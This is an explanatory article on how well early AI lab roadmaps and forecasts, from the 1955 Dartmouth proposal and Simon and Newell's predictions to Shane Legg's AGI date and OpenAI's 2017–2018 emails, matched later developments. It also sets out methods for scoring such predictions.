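# How accurately early AI lab roadmaps and predictions matched later development

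## The plans on record and how they can be checked

Artificial intelligence (AI) labs have written down what they planned to build, and by when, since the field began in the 1950s. These roadmaps set out a technical approach, the computing power it needs, dated milestones, a budget and staffing. Some also give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Outsiders can now read many of these plans through a lawsuit, company blog posts and archived personal blogs, and enough years have passed to compare them with what happened. The fullest records cover OpenAI from 2015 to 2019 and DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg published dated forecasts before the company existed.

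### The laboratories and the authors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it in 2023 with Google Brain, Google's research group for neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights). Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, had finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008 and spent 2009 among neuroscientists at University College London.

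OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit in San Francisco, and its founders saw Google as their main rival. Four of them wrote most of the relevant emails. Sam Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and later became OpenAI's chief executive. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave money and co-chaired the organisation until February 2018. Greg Brockman, an engineer, ran the technical side. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had worked at Google and helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that turned much of the field towards neural networks. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, so its plans have had less time to come true or fail.

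Much in these plans depends on compute, the amount of calculation available for training and running a system, which researchers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's early plans also relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by receiving rewards for the results of its actions, and on self-play, in which it improves by competing against copies of itself. The chatbots that later made the company famous grew out of pretraining, in which engineers train a large model to predict text before adapting it to particular tasks. They improved those models largely by scaling, which means increasing compute, data and model size.

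### The documents

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a 7 December entry on his personal blog, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI. He introduced the entry as his annual review of predictions. A subscriber forwarded the text to a mailing list within a day, and the archived page from Legg's site opens with the same words. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he still agreed with the forecast in 2012. Because he returned to the subject every year, readers can check whether he quietly changed the date.

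OpenAI's founders wrote their plans privately, to one another and above all to Musk, whose money they needed. On 12 July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an email with the subject line "The business of building AGI". He argued that hardware determines how fast AI progresses, listed what AI should achieve within three years, and asked for more processors, more staff and the money to pay for them. Brockman replied to Musk with his own three-year plan on 31 January 2018, nearly nine hours after Musk had told the founders that OpenAI was bound to fail against Google and threatened to reduce his involvement to almost nothing. The plan proposed custom chips, a very large data centre and a much bigger staff.

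These emails became public because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, claiming they had abandoned the nonprofit mission. OpenAI (2024) replied on 5 March with *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a short post that drew on four email exchanges. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), a larger release on 13 December, printed Sutskever's email of 12 July, Brockman's plan and a progress report Sutskever had sent on 12 June 2017.

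Court filings in Musk v. Altman supplied most of the rest. They include Altman's first proposal to Musk in May 2015, a progress report of 20 July 2017, an April 2018 draft of OpenAI's charter, and a March 2019 draft announcing the "capped-profit" company, which limited investors' returns and left a nonprofit in control. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets and marks items from OpenAI's posts with a paperclip symbol. The volunteer who compiled it reports having checked every email for accuracy. The two sets overlap more than the symbols show. OpenAI's March post quotes a November 2015 message in which Musk urged a $1 billion funding commitment, but the archive lists that message as a court document.

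OpenAI chose which emails to release while defending a lawsuit, so they are not a random sample. Sutskever introduced his report of 12 June 2017 as the first in a series he would send every two weeks, but *OpenAI Email Archives* contains only two later reports from that summer, counting the progress notes at the end of the 12 July email.

Some emails exist in two copies, which can differ in content and in timestamp. In December 2018 Musk wrote that humanity's future lay in the hands of one person, whose name OpenAI blacked out. The version in Internal Tech Emails' *Musk v. Altman begins*, taken from the 2026 court record, gives the name as Demis, meaning Hassabis. It also includes Altman's reply, in which he conceded that OpenAI was "not executing nearly fast enough". OpenAI's copy dates Altman's one-line answer in a quarrel over control of the company to the afternoon of 20 September 2017,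 while the court copy printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* dates it to the following morning.

A one-day error does not matter for forecasts that run for months or years. The redactions are a bigger problem. OpenAI blacked out several lines at the end of Sutskever's July email and a block right after Brockman's hiring figures, so readers of those copies cannot tell whether the missing text contains a caveat or another prediction.

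### Forecasts, goals, pitches and conditional plans

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, defined a prediction as anything that constrains our expectation of the future. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and they sorted statements about AI into four types:

- timelines and outcome predictions, which name a milestone and usually a date;
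- scenarios, which state what will follow if certain conditions hold (cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment, for instance);
- plans, which claim that anyone who carries out a given course of action will reach a given goal;
- issues and metastatements, which concern obstacles to AI or the field as a whole.

AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, later published *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, which reports a mistake in the paper. But the paper's sorting is conceptual and does not depend on the data.

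A plan treated as a conditional prediction fails only if its condition is met and the predicted result does not follow. If a laboratory says that 5,000 processors will produce a result but never gets the processors, the missing result is weak evidence about the claim. The expectation that the processors would come was wrong, and that deserves a separate entry. In an email of 26 December 2018, Musk put the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google at 0%, "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". By March 2019 OpenAI had set up its capped-profit company, and Altman told Musk that he was discussing an investment of several billion dollars. Musk's condition arguably no longer held, so later events may not be a clean test of his estimate.

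Armstrong and Sotala's division has no separate place for goals or sales pitches, and the emails contain many of both. A goal states what the author wants. Brockman wrote that he "would like" to reach 900 staff by the end of 2020, but a shortfall might reflect a lack of money or a change of mind as easily as poor foresight. A pitch asks the reader for something, though its author may phrase it as a forecast. Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might arrive within ten years, which is better evidence of their persuasiveness than of what either man expected.

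Predictions are hard to separate from wishes, even on a blog. In *The Teenies*, Legg predicted that more groups would start AGI projects, particularly from 2015, and that these projects would become more mainstream and better funded. A commenter answered that this sounded "more like a wish than a prediction". Legg did want such projects, and in another 2009 blog post, quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he had proposed a parent organisation that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. However, an author's wishes do not make a forecast false, and a checker can score its dated, observable part while remembering what the author hoped to gain.

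### Scoring

Checking a prediction requires a resolution criterion, the test that decides whether it came true. Ideally the forecaster sets it in advance, but these emails almost never include one, so someone has to supply it afterwards, which leaves room for bias in either direction. Armstrong and Sotala recommend looking for the most reasonable version that evidence could confirm or refute, and they warn against broadening a disliked claim or narrowing a favoured one. Some statements, such as Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, can be checked as written, while others need close reading to establish what would confirm or refute them.

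Predictions about AGI are the hardest to check because their definitions of it differ, and a machine could meet one definition but not another. In 2009 Legg predicted that sceptics would deny that human-level AI had arrived even when it had, which implies that observers would not agree on a test. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he later gave even odds of there being, by 2028, an agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. OpenAI's draft charter of April 2018 applied the term to systems that outperform humans "at most economically-valuable creative work".

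Once the criterion is settled, four verdicts cover the cases:

- on time: the criterion was satisfied by the stated date;
- late: it was satisfied after that date;
- wrong: the date has passed and nothing has satisfied the criterion, or events have ruled it out;
- cannot be decided: the wording is too vague, the condition never held, or the public record is too thin.

The lateness ratio measures how late an event was relative to its forecast. It is the time the event took divided by the time the forecaster allowed, both counted from the day of the prediction. A result promised in two years that takes five has a ratio of 2.5, and a ratio below 1 means the result came early. If an event has not happened yet, the time elapsed so far gives a minimum ratio. The same delay has a much larger effect on short forecasts, since being a month late gives a ratio of 2 on a one-month forecast and about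 1.02 on a five-year one. The delay in days or years should therefore be reported alongside the ratio.

Where a forecaster gives probabilities, the Brier score applies. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all predictions:

- 90% on an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and 70% on one that does not scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.
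- The average is 0.25, which is also what a forecaster earns by answering 50% every time.

Few sentences in the OpenAI emails give a probability, and reading "we will" as 100% would give every miss the worst possible score of 1, which seems harsh for ordinary office prose. Legg's forecast suits the method better because he gave a probability distribution, with a most likely year of 2025, an average of 2028 and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. The average is later than the most likely year because of the weight he put on the 2030s, so anyone checking his forecast as a single date must say which figure they are using.

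### A worked case: one-against-one Dota 2

Dota 2 is an online battle game, normally for two teams of five. In the one-against-one version, a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower (Synced, 2018). On 12 June 2017, Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI would "solve" this version "in 1 month", which sets a deadline of 12 July. He did not define "solve", but he is very unlikely to have meant it in the mathematical sense of finding perfect play.

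OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives a dated list of matches, and three readings of "solve" lead to three different verdicts.

| What "solve" means | What happened | Days from 12 June | Lateness ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a very strong player once | Narrow first win over a semi-professional tester, 8 July | 26 | 0.9 | On time |
| Beat the best professionals | Wins from 7 August, ending with Dendi on stage on 11 August | 60 | 2.0 | Late |
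| Leave people no way to win | Players were still finding winning tricks in August | More than 60 | Above 2 | Wrong |

The middle reading is the most reasonable, and it makes the result 30 days late. Sutskever used a similar standard on 20 July, when he wrote that the bot was on track to "beat all humans". On the day of the deadline, he had reported that the bot beat OpenAI's best test player, one of the top 30 in North America, but that opponents could still exploit it "by playing weirdly".

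The dates are fairly secure. Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion* also dates the win over SumaiL, whom OpenAI ranked as the top one-against-one player, to 10 August and the win over Dendi to 11 August. Synced reports that the bot was beating professionals by July, which conflicts with OpenAI's list. The list is more reliable because OpenAI published it within days and named the opponents.

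What the bot could do is less certain. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the announcement of 11 August, said that the bot had learned the game "from scratch by self-play". Five days later OpenAI wrote that staff had given it some coaching, by approving a few dozen sets of items for it to buy and training one opening manoeuvre separately. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, guessed that it could play only one of the game's roughly 100 characters, against an opponent using the same one. OpenAI maintained that the bot had played under standard tournament rules, with no simplifications to help it.

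A shortage of hardware could explain the delay, but it does not change the verdict on the forecast, because Sutskever did not make his Dota forecast conditional on getting more. He had also written on 12 June that winning the one-against-one game would take more compute, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors within one or two months. On 12 July he was still asking to go from 600 processors to 5,000.

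The forecast was bolder than a ratio of 2 suggests. In early June the bot had only just beaten a tester rated above about 15% of players, and Sutskever predicted it would reach the top of the game within weeks. It took two months. On 20 July he predicted that the bot would beat all humans within another month, and he told Musk that it was "no longer exploitable". It beat Dendi 22 days after that forecast, which counts as on time by the same professional standard, with a ratio of about 0.7. But at the August tournament OpenAI let players try anything they liked in more than 1,000 games, and they found three kinds of trick that beat the bot.

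## Plans of the first AI laboratories, 1955 to 1993

The oldest AI plans are easier to judge than OpenAI's because their deadlines passed long ago. Five plans span the period from the naming of the field to the early 1990s: a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, a set of ten-year predictions by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, a government programme in Japan, another in the United States, and Douglas Lenat's Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense for a computer.

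### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955, John McCarthy of Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of research on what they called artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) suggested that ten people work for two months in 1956. They would start from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

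The 1955 Dartmouth proposal mainly predicted that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of four problems, which were getting machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. It did not predict human-level AI by the end of the summer. Rochester was even more cautious in his own section. He wanted machines to show originality, and he thought researchers would probably achieve this eventually, either by copying the brain or by writing programs for problems that require originality. But he could not say "how many years or generations it would take".

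The four men saw software as the bottleneck. Existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, they wrote, but the bigger obstacle was their own inability to write programs that made full use of the machines. So they asked for people rather than equipment. McCarthy and colleagues put the cost at $13,500, more than half of it to pay six academics $1,200 each. (The items they list add up to only $13,000, so one of the figures must contain a slip.)

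The foundation gave $7,500, according to both Philanthropy Roundtable and McCarthy's *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). McCarthy wrote from memory and thought he had asked for $15,000, but he had organised the workshop and knew its problems firsthand. The money did not come through until December, when most people already had summer plans. Some invitees never came, and almost all the others came for short periods that did not all overlap. McCarthy recalled no real joint work and no report.

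The forecast depended on a group working together for a summer, and no such group formed. The lack of a breakthrough is therefore weak evidence against what the four believed about the science, though they clearly misjudged how easily they could gather ten busy people. Some useful work followed. Minsky suggested geometry as a subject for automated reasoning, and by 1959 Herbert Gelernter at IBM had a program that proved geometry theorems. McCarthy borrowed the idea of list processing from Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw, and in 1958 he began work on Lisp, which became the standard programming language of AI research.

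Their view of hardware proved less accurate. Muehlhauser (2016) found in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that Minsky still held a version of it in 1961. Minsky told a panel that year that an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A Samsung Galaxy S6 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.

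Machines eventually learned to use language fluently through neural networks trained with far more computing power than anyone had in 1955. The proposal listed "neuron nets" among its seven topics, but there was no strong reason at the time to bet on them. Rochester had been simulating such networks at IBM and reported that he had not yet learned from them how to solve problems requiring originality. In 1963 Shannon noted that simulated networks had at most a few thousand cells, and he expected nothing very spectacular from them for a decade or two.

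### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Simon was a political scientist and economist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, and Newell worked there and at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute. Unlike most of the Dartmouth visitors, they had a working program, the Logic Theorist, which they had written with Shaw. It looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's work on the logical foundations of mathematics, using rules of thumb (heuristics) to pick promising steps.

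On 14 November 1957 Simon told a banquet of operations researchers what he and Newell expected within ten years. The speech appeared in print as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes much of the argument. Simon argued that computers could already handle problems that can be stated in numbers and solved by a known method, but that most important executive decisions are not like that. Heuristic programs had begun to work on less tidy problems, and he extrapolated from the speed of research. He also warned that successful examples were still very few. The four predictions included no budget or hardware estimate.

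| By November 1967, a computer will … | Clearest fulfilment | Lateness ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov, May 1997 | 4.0 | Late |
| discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proves the Robbins conjecture, October 1996 | 3.9 | Late |
| write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | *Illiac Suite*, on Simon's own, looser test | – | Cannot be decided |
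| provide the form of most theories in psychology | None by 1967 | – | Wrong |

Simon judged his own predictions much more generously. He told Stewart (1994), in *Omni Interview*, that all of them except the chess prediction had come true within the ten years, though he allowed that people could quibble over the word "most" in the psychology one. But he loosened two of the predictions when he retold them. He described the music as "of aesthetic interest", where the original had said critics would credit it with considerable aesthetic value, and he left out the requirement that the theorem be new.

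The changes matter because the looser versions of the predictions were almost true when he made them. As evidence for the music prediction, he had played computer compositions by Hiller and Isaacson, of the University of Illinois, to several professional musicians without identifying the pieces, and the musicians found them aesthetically interesting. In the 1957 speech he had said that a competent judge thought the same of music from the university's ILLIAC computer. The Logic Theorist was already proving old theorems. The Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, is a fairer test of the theorem prediction, although a person had posed it and mathematicians could argue about its importance.

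Gigerenzer and Goldstein point out in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that Simon and Newell's prediction about psychology failed even though it also covered theories that took the form of qualitative statements about computer programs. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which they examined, should have been among the first to adopt the approach, but as late as 1969 it had run no simulations of thinking on its computer. In 1965–66 the computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of which went to debugging and maintenance. Psychologists accepted the idea only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s, an explanation Simon found convincing. He and Newell had overlooked how long it would take their colleagues to get usable machines.

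Chess is the best documented of the four predictions. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, objected that IBM had built Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov and that it would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds for the world title. That is a fair reading of "champion", but few people now would dispute that computers passed the best humans around that time. Simon blamed the delay on a huge increase in work on computer chess that he had expected but that never came. He told Stewart in 1994 that the job would take 40 years instead of 10, which pointed to 1997, the year Deep Blue won. This revised forecast was excellent, but looking three years ahead was much easier than looking ten years ahead.

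Simon was wrong about how a computer would beat the world chess champion. He and Newell wanted a program that played as people do, by looking at a few good moves, and theirs lost to a ten-year-old. Simon estimated that a grandmaster considers no more than about 100 possibilities at once, while the best chess computer of 1994 examined 50 million positions before moving. According to Fernand Gobet's obituary of Simon, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, he was pleased by Deep Blue's victory but disappointed that it won by brute force. His 1957 speech was a good guide to whether a machine would ever beat the champion, but anyone who used it to choose a research method would have chosen the wrong one.

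In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon still called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons.

### How widespread the optimism was

Simon may not have been typical of his field. Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and traced many published predictions to their original sources. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate what the best-known quotations show.

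One of Muehlhauser's examples is Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in face-to-face services, some kinds of problem solving and jobs in rough physical surroundings, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was forecasting human-level AI. This reading seems a little generous, because Simon was discussing which jobs people would keep for economic reasons, and he did say that machines would be technically capable of all of them.

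Minsky may never have made the most extreme forecast of the period, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. Brad Darrach attributed it to him in a November 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Minsky denied it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the Stanford researchers, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach had described the robot hurrying from office to office, although the team had never demonstrated anything for him. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

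Minsky's denial does not establish what he believed at the time. He later said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that view dates from 1981. The *Life* quotation is too doubtful to score. Minsky's 1967 book is a better test. In it he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", and this prediction was wrong even if a generation means 30 years.

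Other early forecasts were nearly as bold. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would start designing better machines in 1978, setting off an explosion in science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 guess. McCarthy was probably an optimist too. He founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, and 25 years later the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that its aim had been to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

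Some people with equally good credentials were sceptical. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, admitted that he was no expert on computers. At the 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky both pressed him to be more optimistic, but neither persuaded him. When Minsky offered to bet on what the IBM 704 could eventually do, Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to see it. Muehlhauser also thinks that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 report for RAND attacked the AI methods of the day, was largely right and for roughly the right reasons.

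The earliest survey he found dates from 1972 and covers 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. It shows how divided they were:

- 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years;
- 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years;
- 42% thought they would take more than 50 years.

No comparable survey exists for the 1950s, when optimism may have been stronger. But Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications give no timetable, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write one down. The famous predictions therefore probably over-represent the optimists.

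By the mid-1970s most researchers had become wary of such forecasts. Muehlhauser thinks the next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to one narrow task. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn one another what would happen if they oversold these programs. Governments and industry made the most ambitious plans of that decade.

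### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the following year it opened a research institute in Tokyo dedicated to the work. The planners wanted machines that could hold a conversation, translate between languages and reason from large stores of knowledge. They expected to build them using logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws the conclusions. Because drawing conclusions one at a time is slow, they planned to build special hardware that would draw many in parallel.

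Japan's Fifth Generation project had unusually precise targets. Its planners aimed for computers that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second, when the computers of the day managed perhaps 100,000. They also wanted a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would do 90% of the work and leave the rest to people. The government spent more than 50 billion yen, or roughly $400 million, on the project.

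By 1992 the institute's parallel machines had passed 100 million inferences a second, so the engineers reached the lower end of their speed target on time. But the machines could not converse or translate at the planned level. The planners were wrong to think that fast logical inference would enable computers to use language. Ordinary workstations were also improving so quickly that few customers had a reason to buy special machines. Computers reached the translation goal in the 2010s at the latest, using neural networks trained on enormous collections of translated text, without logic programming.

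### Strategic Computing

The Fifth Generation project alarmed officials in Washington. In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds new military technology, sent Congress its plan for Strategic Computing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes it as a ten-year, billion-dollar programme with an application for each of the main services: robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle-management software for the Navy. The plan, quoted in Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, raised the prospect of completely autonomous land, sea and air vehicles capable of reconnaissance and attack missions far from base.

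DARPA expected the three applications to use advances in chips, computer design and AI software, and each application had to demonstrate a better prototype every year. Managers also used the applications to steer the rest of the research. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* gives the example of speech recognition, where DARPA set its targets with these uses in mind. Computers were to understand, in real time, 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy place.

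Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned, is the fullest account of the programme. It describes the imagined machine as one that would run ten billion instructions per second and see, hear, speak and think like a human. The encyclopedia entry *Strategic Computing Initiative* quotes that description and adds that by the late 1980s the programme was clearly going to fall short. Different companies and universities were building the parts, and DARPA had counted on joining them into a single system later.

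The land vehicle had the clearest schedule. It was to follow a road in 1985, avoid obstacles in 1986 and cross open country in 1987. It did follow a road in 1985, for about a kilometre. *Computer intelligence*, a press report from the period, put its speed at 3 miles per hour and said its vision system sometimes had trouble telling a log from a shadow. The researchers blamed the billions of calculations that each scene required, and they hoped to reach about 40 miles per hour with better computers. DARPA wound down the project at the end of the decade, well before anyone had a vehicle the Army could use.

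Computer hardware was only part of the problem. In 2005 a Stanford team won a DARPA race with a driverless car that covered 132 miles of desert, averaging about 19 miles per hour. The car had much faster computers than its predecessor, but it also had satellite positioning and better laser sensors, and its software had learned from examples which ground was safe to drive on. DARPA was right that a vehicle could do this, but expected it well over a decade too early.

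The other two applications were the pilot's associate and battle management. Contractors got the pilot's associate working in simulators by the early 1990s, but no operational fighter carried it. Battle management came closest to success, perhaps because planning software can be useful without being intelligent. The Pacific Fleet tried out an expert system for reassigning ships, and in 1991 the US military used a DARPA-backed planning tool called DART to organise transport for the Gulf War.

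Speech recognition eventually passed the office target too. Commercial dictation programs had vocabularies of more than 10,000 words by the late 1990s, and they relied more on statistics gathered from recordings than on rules written by linguists.

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who had little faith in expert systems, took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987 and cut spending on AI sharply. His cuts make it harder to say how far the original plan would have got, although the vehicle was already having trouble with shadows before then.

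### Cyc

American companies also responded to the Fifth Generation project by setting up a research consortium in Texas called the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Douglas Lenat started Cyc there in 1984. He thought expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked the everyday knowledge that people never bother to state, for example that someone who has died stays dead. He planned to have staff enter this knowledge by hand, as logical rules, for about ten years, after which Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading.

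In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 1990 he and his colleagues were discussing a number on the order of 100 million rules. In 2017, after more than 30 years, Cyc held roughly 25 million rules and its staff had put in well over 1,000 person-years. That is about 100 times as many rules and at least three times as much labour as he had first estimated. The ratio for rules is rough because Lenat's team changed how they wrote and counted them, but the estimate was far too low by any reasonable count. Cyc never became able to take over its own learning by reading.

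Lenat's plan is in some ways a cleaner test than the others because he got most of what he asked for. His project continued after the consortium ended, stayed funded through commercial and government contracts, and kept using the same basic method until his death in 2023. The result is therefore hard to blame on slow computers or impatient sponsors. Lenat underestimated how much people know, and he was probably wrong that anyone could write it down. Language models now answer many of the everyday questions he had in mind, using knowledge they gained from pretraining on text that people wrote for other reasons. However, they cannot give a reliable chain of logical steps behind each answer, which Cyc could often do and Lenat cared about a great deal.

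## The technical routes the laboratories bet on

Lenat had tried to write down everything a machine would need to know. Hardly anyone at DeepMind or OpenAI thought this could work, and both laboratories set out to build systems that learn. They were much less sure what those systems should learn from. Over about ten years, they moved from mainly using games and simulated worlds to mainly using human writing. Since 2024, they have also used far more reinforcement learning to train models that have already learned from that writing.

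### Legg's brain-like design

Legg's 2009 post contained a technical forecast as well as a date for AGI. He thought the brain resembled a sensible design for an AGI, with two main parts. One was a reinforcement learning system that used a form of temporal difference learning, in which an animal or program adjusts its estimate of future reward whenever the next moment turns out better or worse than expected. The other was the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he thought held a learned model of the world.

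Experts told Legg that they already had a good idea of how the brain does reinforcement learning, but he suspected that neuroscientists studying the cortex would be of little use to AGI designers for at least five years. He therefore looked to machine learning for a substitute. He guessed that within ten years "deep belief networks" and several related methods would produce models good enough to fill the role of the cortex. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto had introduced deep belief networks in 2006. Researchers trained them one layer at a time, with each layer learning to reproduce the patterns in the layer below, until the whole network could generate examples similar to its training data.

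A reader objected in the comments that he had read a fair number of neuroscience papers and found nothing distinctly relevant to AGI. Legg replied that people had often told him reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI either, and that its presence in the brain was a good hint that they were wrong. He reasoned that the brain is a working design and each fact about it rules out many others, so he expected the search to narrow very quickly.

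Legg picked the wrong methods. After AlexNet in 2012, researchers found that they could train deep networks directly, using large datasets and fast graphics chips, and they soon gave up on deep belief networks. None of the other methods he named became important to the field either. But he had ended his list with "etc.", and he had also described what the method needed to do, which was to learn a layered model that can generate sequences of data. Language models do this with text. By the end of 2019, when his ten years ran out, OpenAI's GPT-2 could write a few plausible paragraphs. It was nowhere near able to act as the cortex of an AGI, so the forecast was too early even if language models count as one of the methods he meant.

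### DeepMind: neuroscience, rewards and games

Hassabis presented a similar plan in a talk called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI" at a San Francisco conference in August 2010. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis rejected two existing routes. He argued that researchers who programmed rules by hand had failed because the mind was too subtle to describe that way. Those who wanted to copy the brain's wiring, he said, were working at the wrong level, as if they hoped to understand Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors. Hassabis wanted to copy the brain's general methods, such as how it forms memories. Recent studies had suggested that the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep.

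Hassabis chose games as the training ground. A game is self-contained, has clear rules and runs much faster than real life, so a program can gather a lifetime of experience in days. He also had personal reasons. He had been one of the best chess players in the world for his age, had designed video games for a living, and had talked since 1997 about building a program to beat the best human Go player.

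DeepMind's first major result came in 2013, when it trained a neural network called DQN to play Atari video games. DQN received the screen's pixels and the score, and learned which joystick movements led to more points. It also stored its past experiences and trained on random samples of them, which is close to the replay that Hassabis had described in 2010. The researchers used the same design for every game but trained a new copy for each one.

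AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, in Seoul in March 2016. Hodson reports that experts had expected this to take another decade. The program first learned to imitate moves from expert human games, then improved by playing against itself. During a match, it searched through likely continuations. Its successor AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without any human games, and MuZero later mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being told the rules. *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (Hassabis, 2019) counted MuZero among the year's advances.

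AlphaFold, DeepMind's most useful result, owes less to this programme than it may seem. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It won an international contest in 2018, and a redesigned version largely solved the problem in 2020. Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work, told Fortune (*How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*, 2026) that DeepMind had since predicted the structures of all 200 million known proteins and that more than 3 million researchers used the results. But AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory, not from rewards or self-play, and its designers drew on biology and chemistry far more than on neuroscience. DeepMind's mission was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, but AlphaFold, a specialised program, solved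 a major scientific problem before anyone had built a general one.

Hassabis's 2019 review covered proteins, StarCraft, wind farms and wildlife in the Serengeti, but no language model, although OpenAI had announced GPT-2 ten months earlier. Google Brain researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, in 2017. Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind in 2023, largely to build Gemini, its own family of language models. Hassabis told Fortune that even Google did not have enough compute for two such projects. DeepMind had to change direction even though its original route had produced the best game-playing programs in the world.

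### What OpenAI thought was missing in 2016

OpenAI began without a single favoured route. In February 2016 Musk wrote to the other founders that he was surprised researchers were taking so long to get machines to form concepts. He thought that linking many deep networks together was probably the right approach. Sutskever's reply, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, was more careful. Solving concepts would not be enough, he wrote, and he named three other unsolved problems:

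- unsupervised learning, or learning from data that nobody has labelled;
- transfer learning, or using what was learned on one task to do another;
- lifetime learning, or continuing to learn without a fixed end to training.

He added that the field was "doing pretty badly with language". The main obstacle was a lack of key ideas, in his view, and large computer clusters mattered less. (By the summer of 2017 he had reversed this emphasis.)

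Sutskever's list has aged well, although he did not foresee how closely the items were connected. Training on unlabelled text, a form of unsupervised learning, also improved transfer learning and language ability. Lifetime learning is still a weakness of language models, which mostly stop changing after release.

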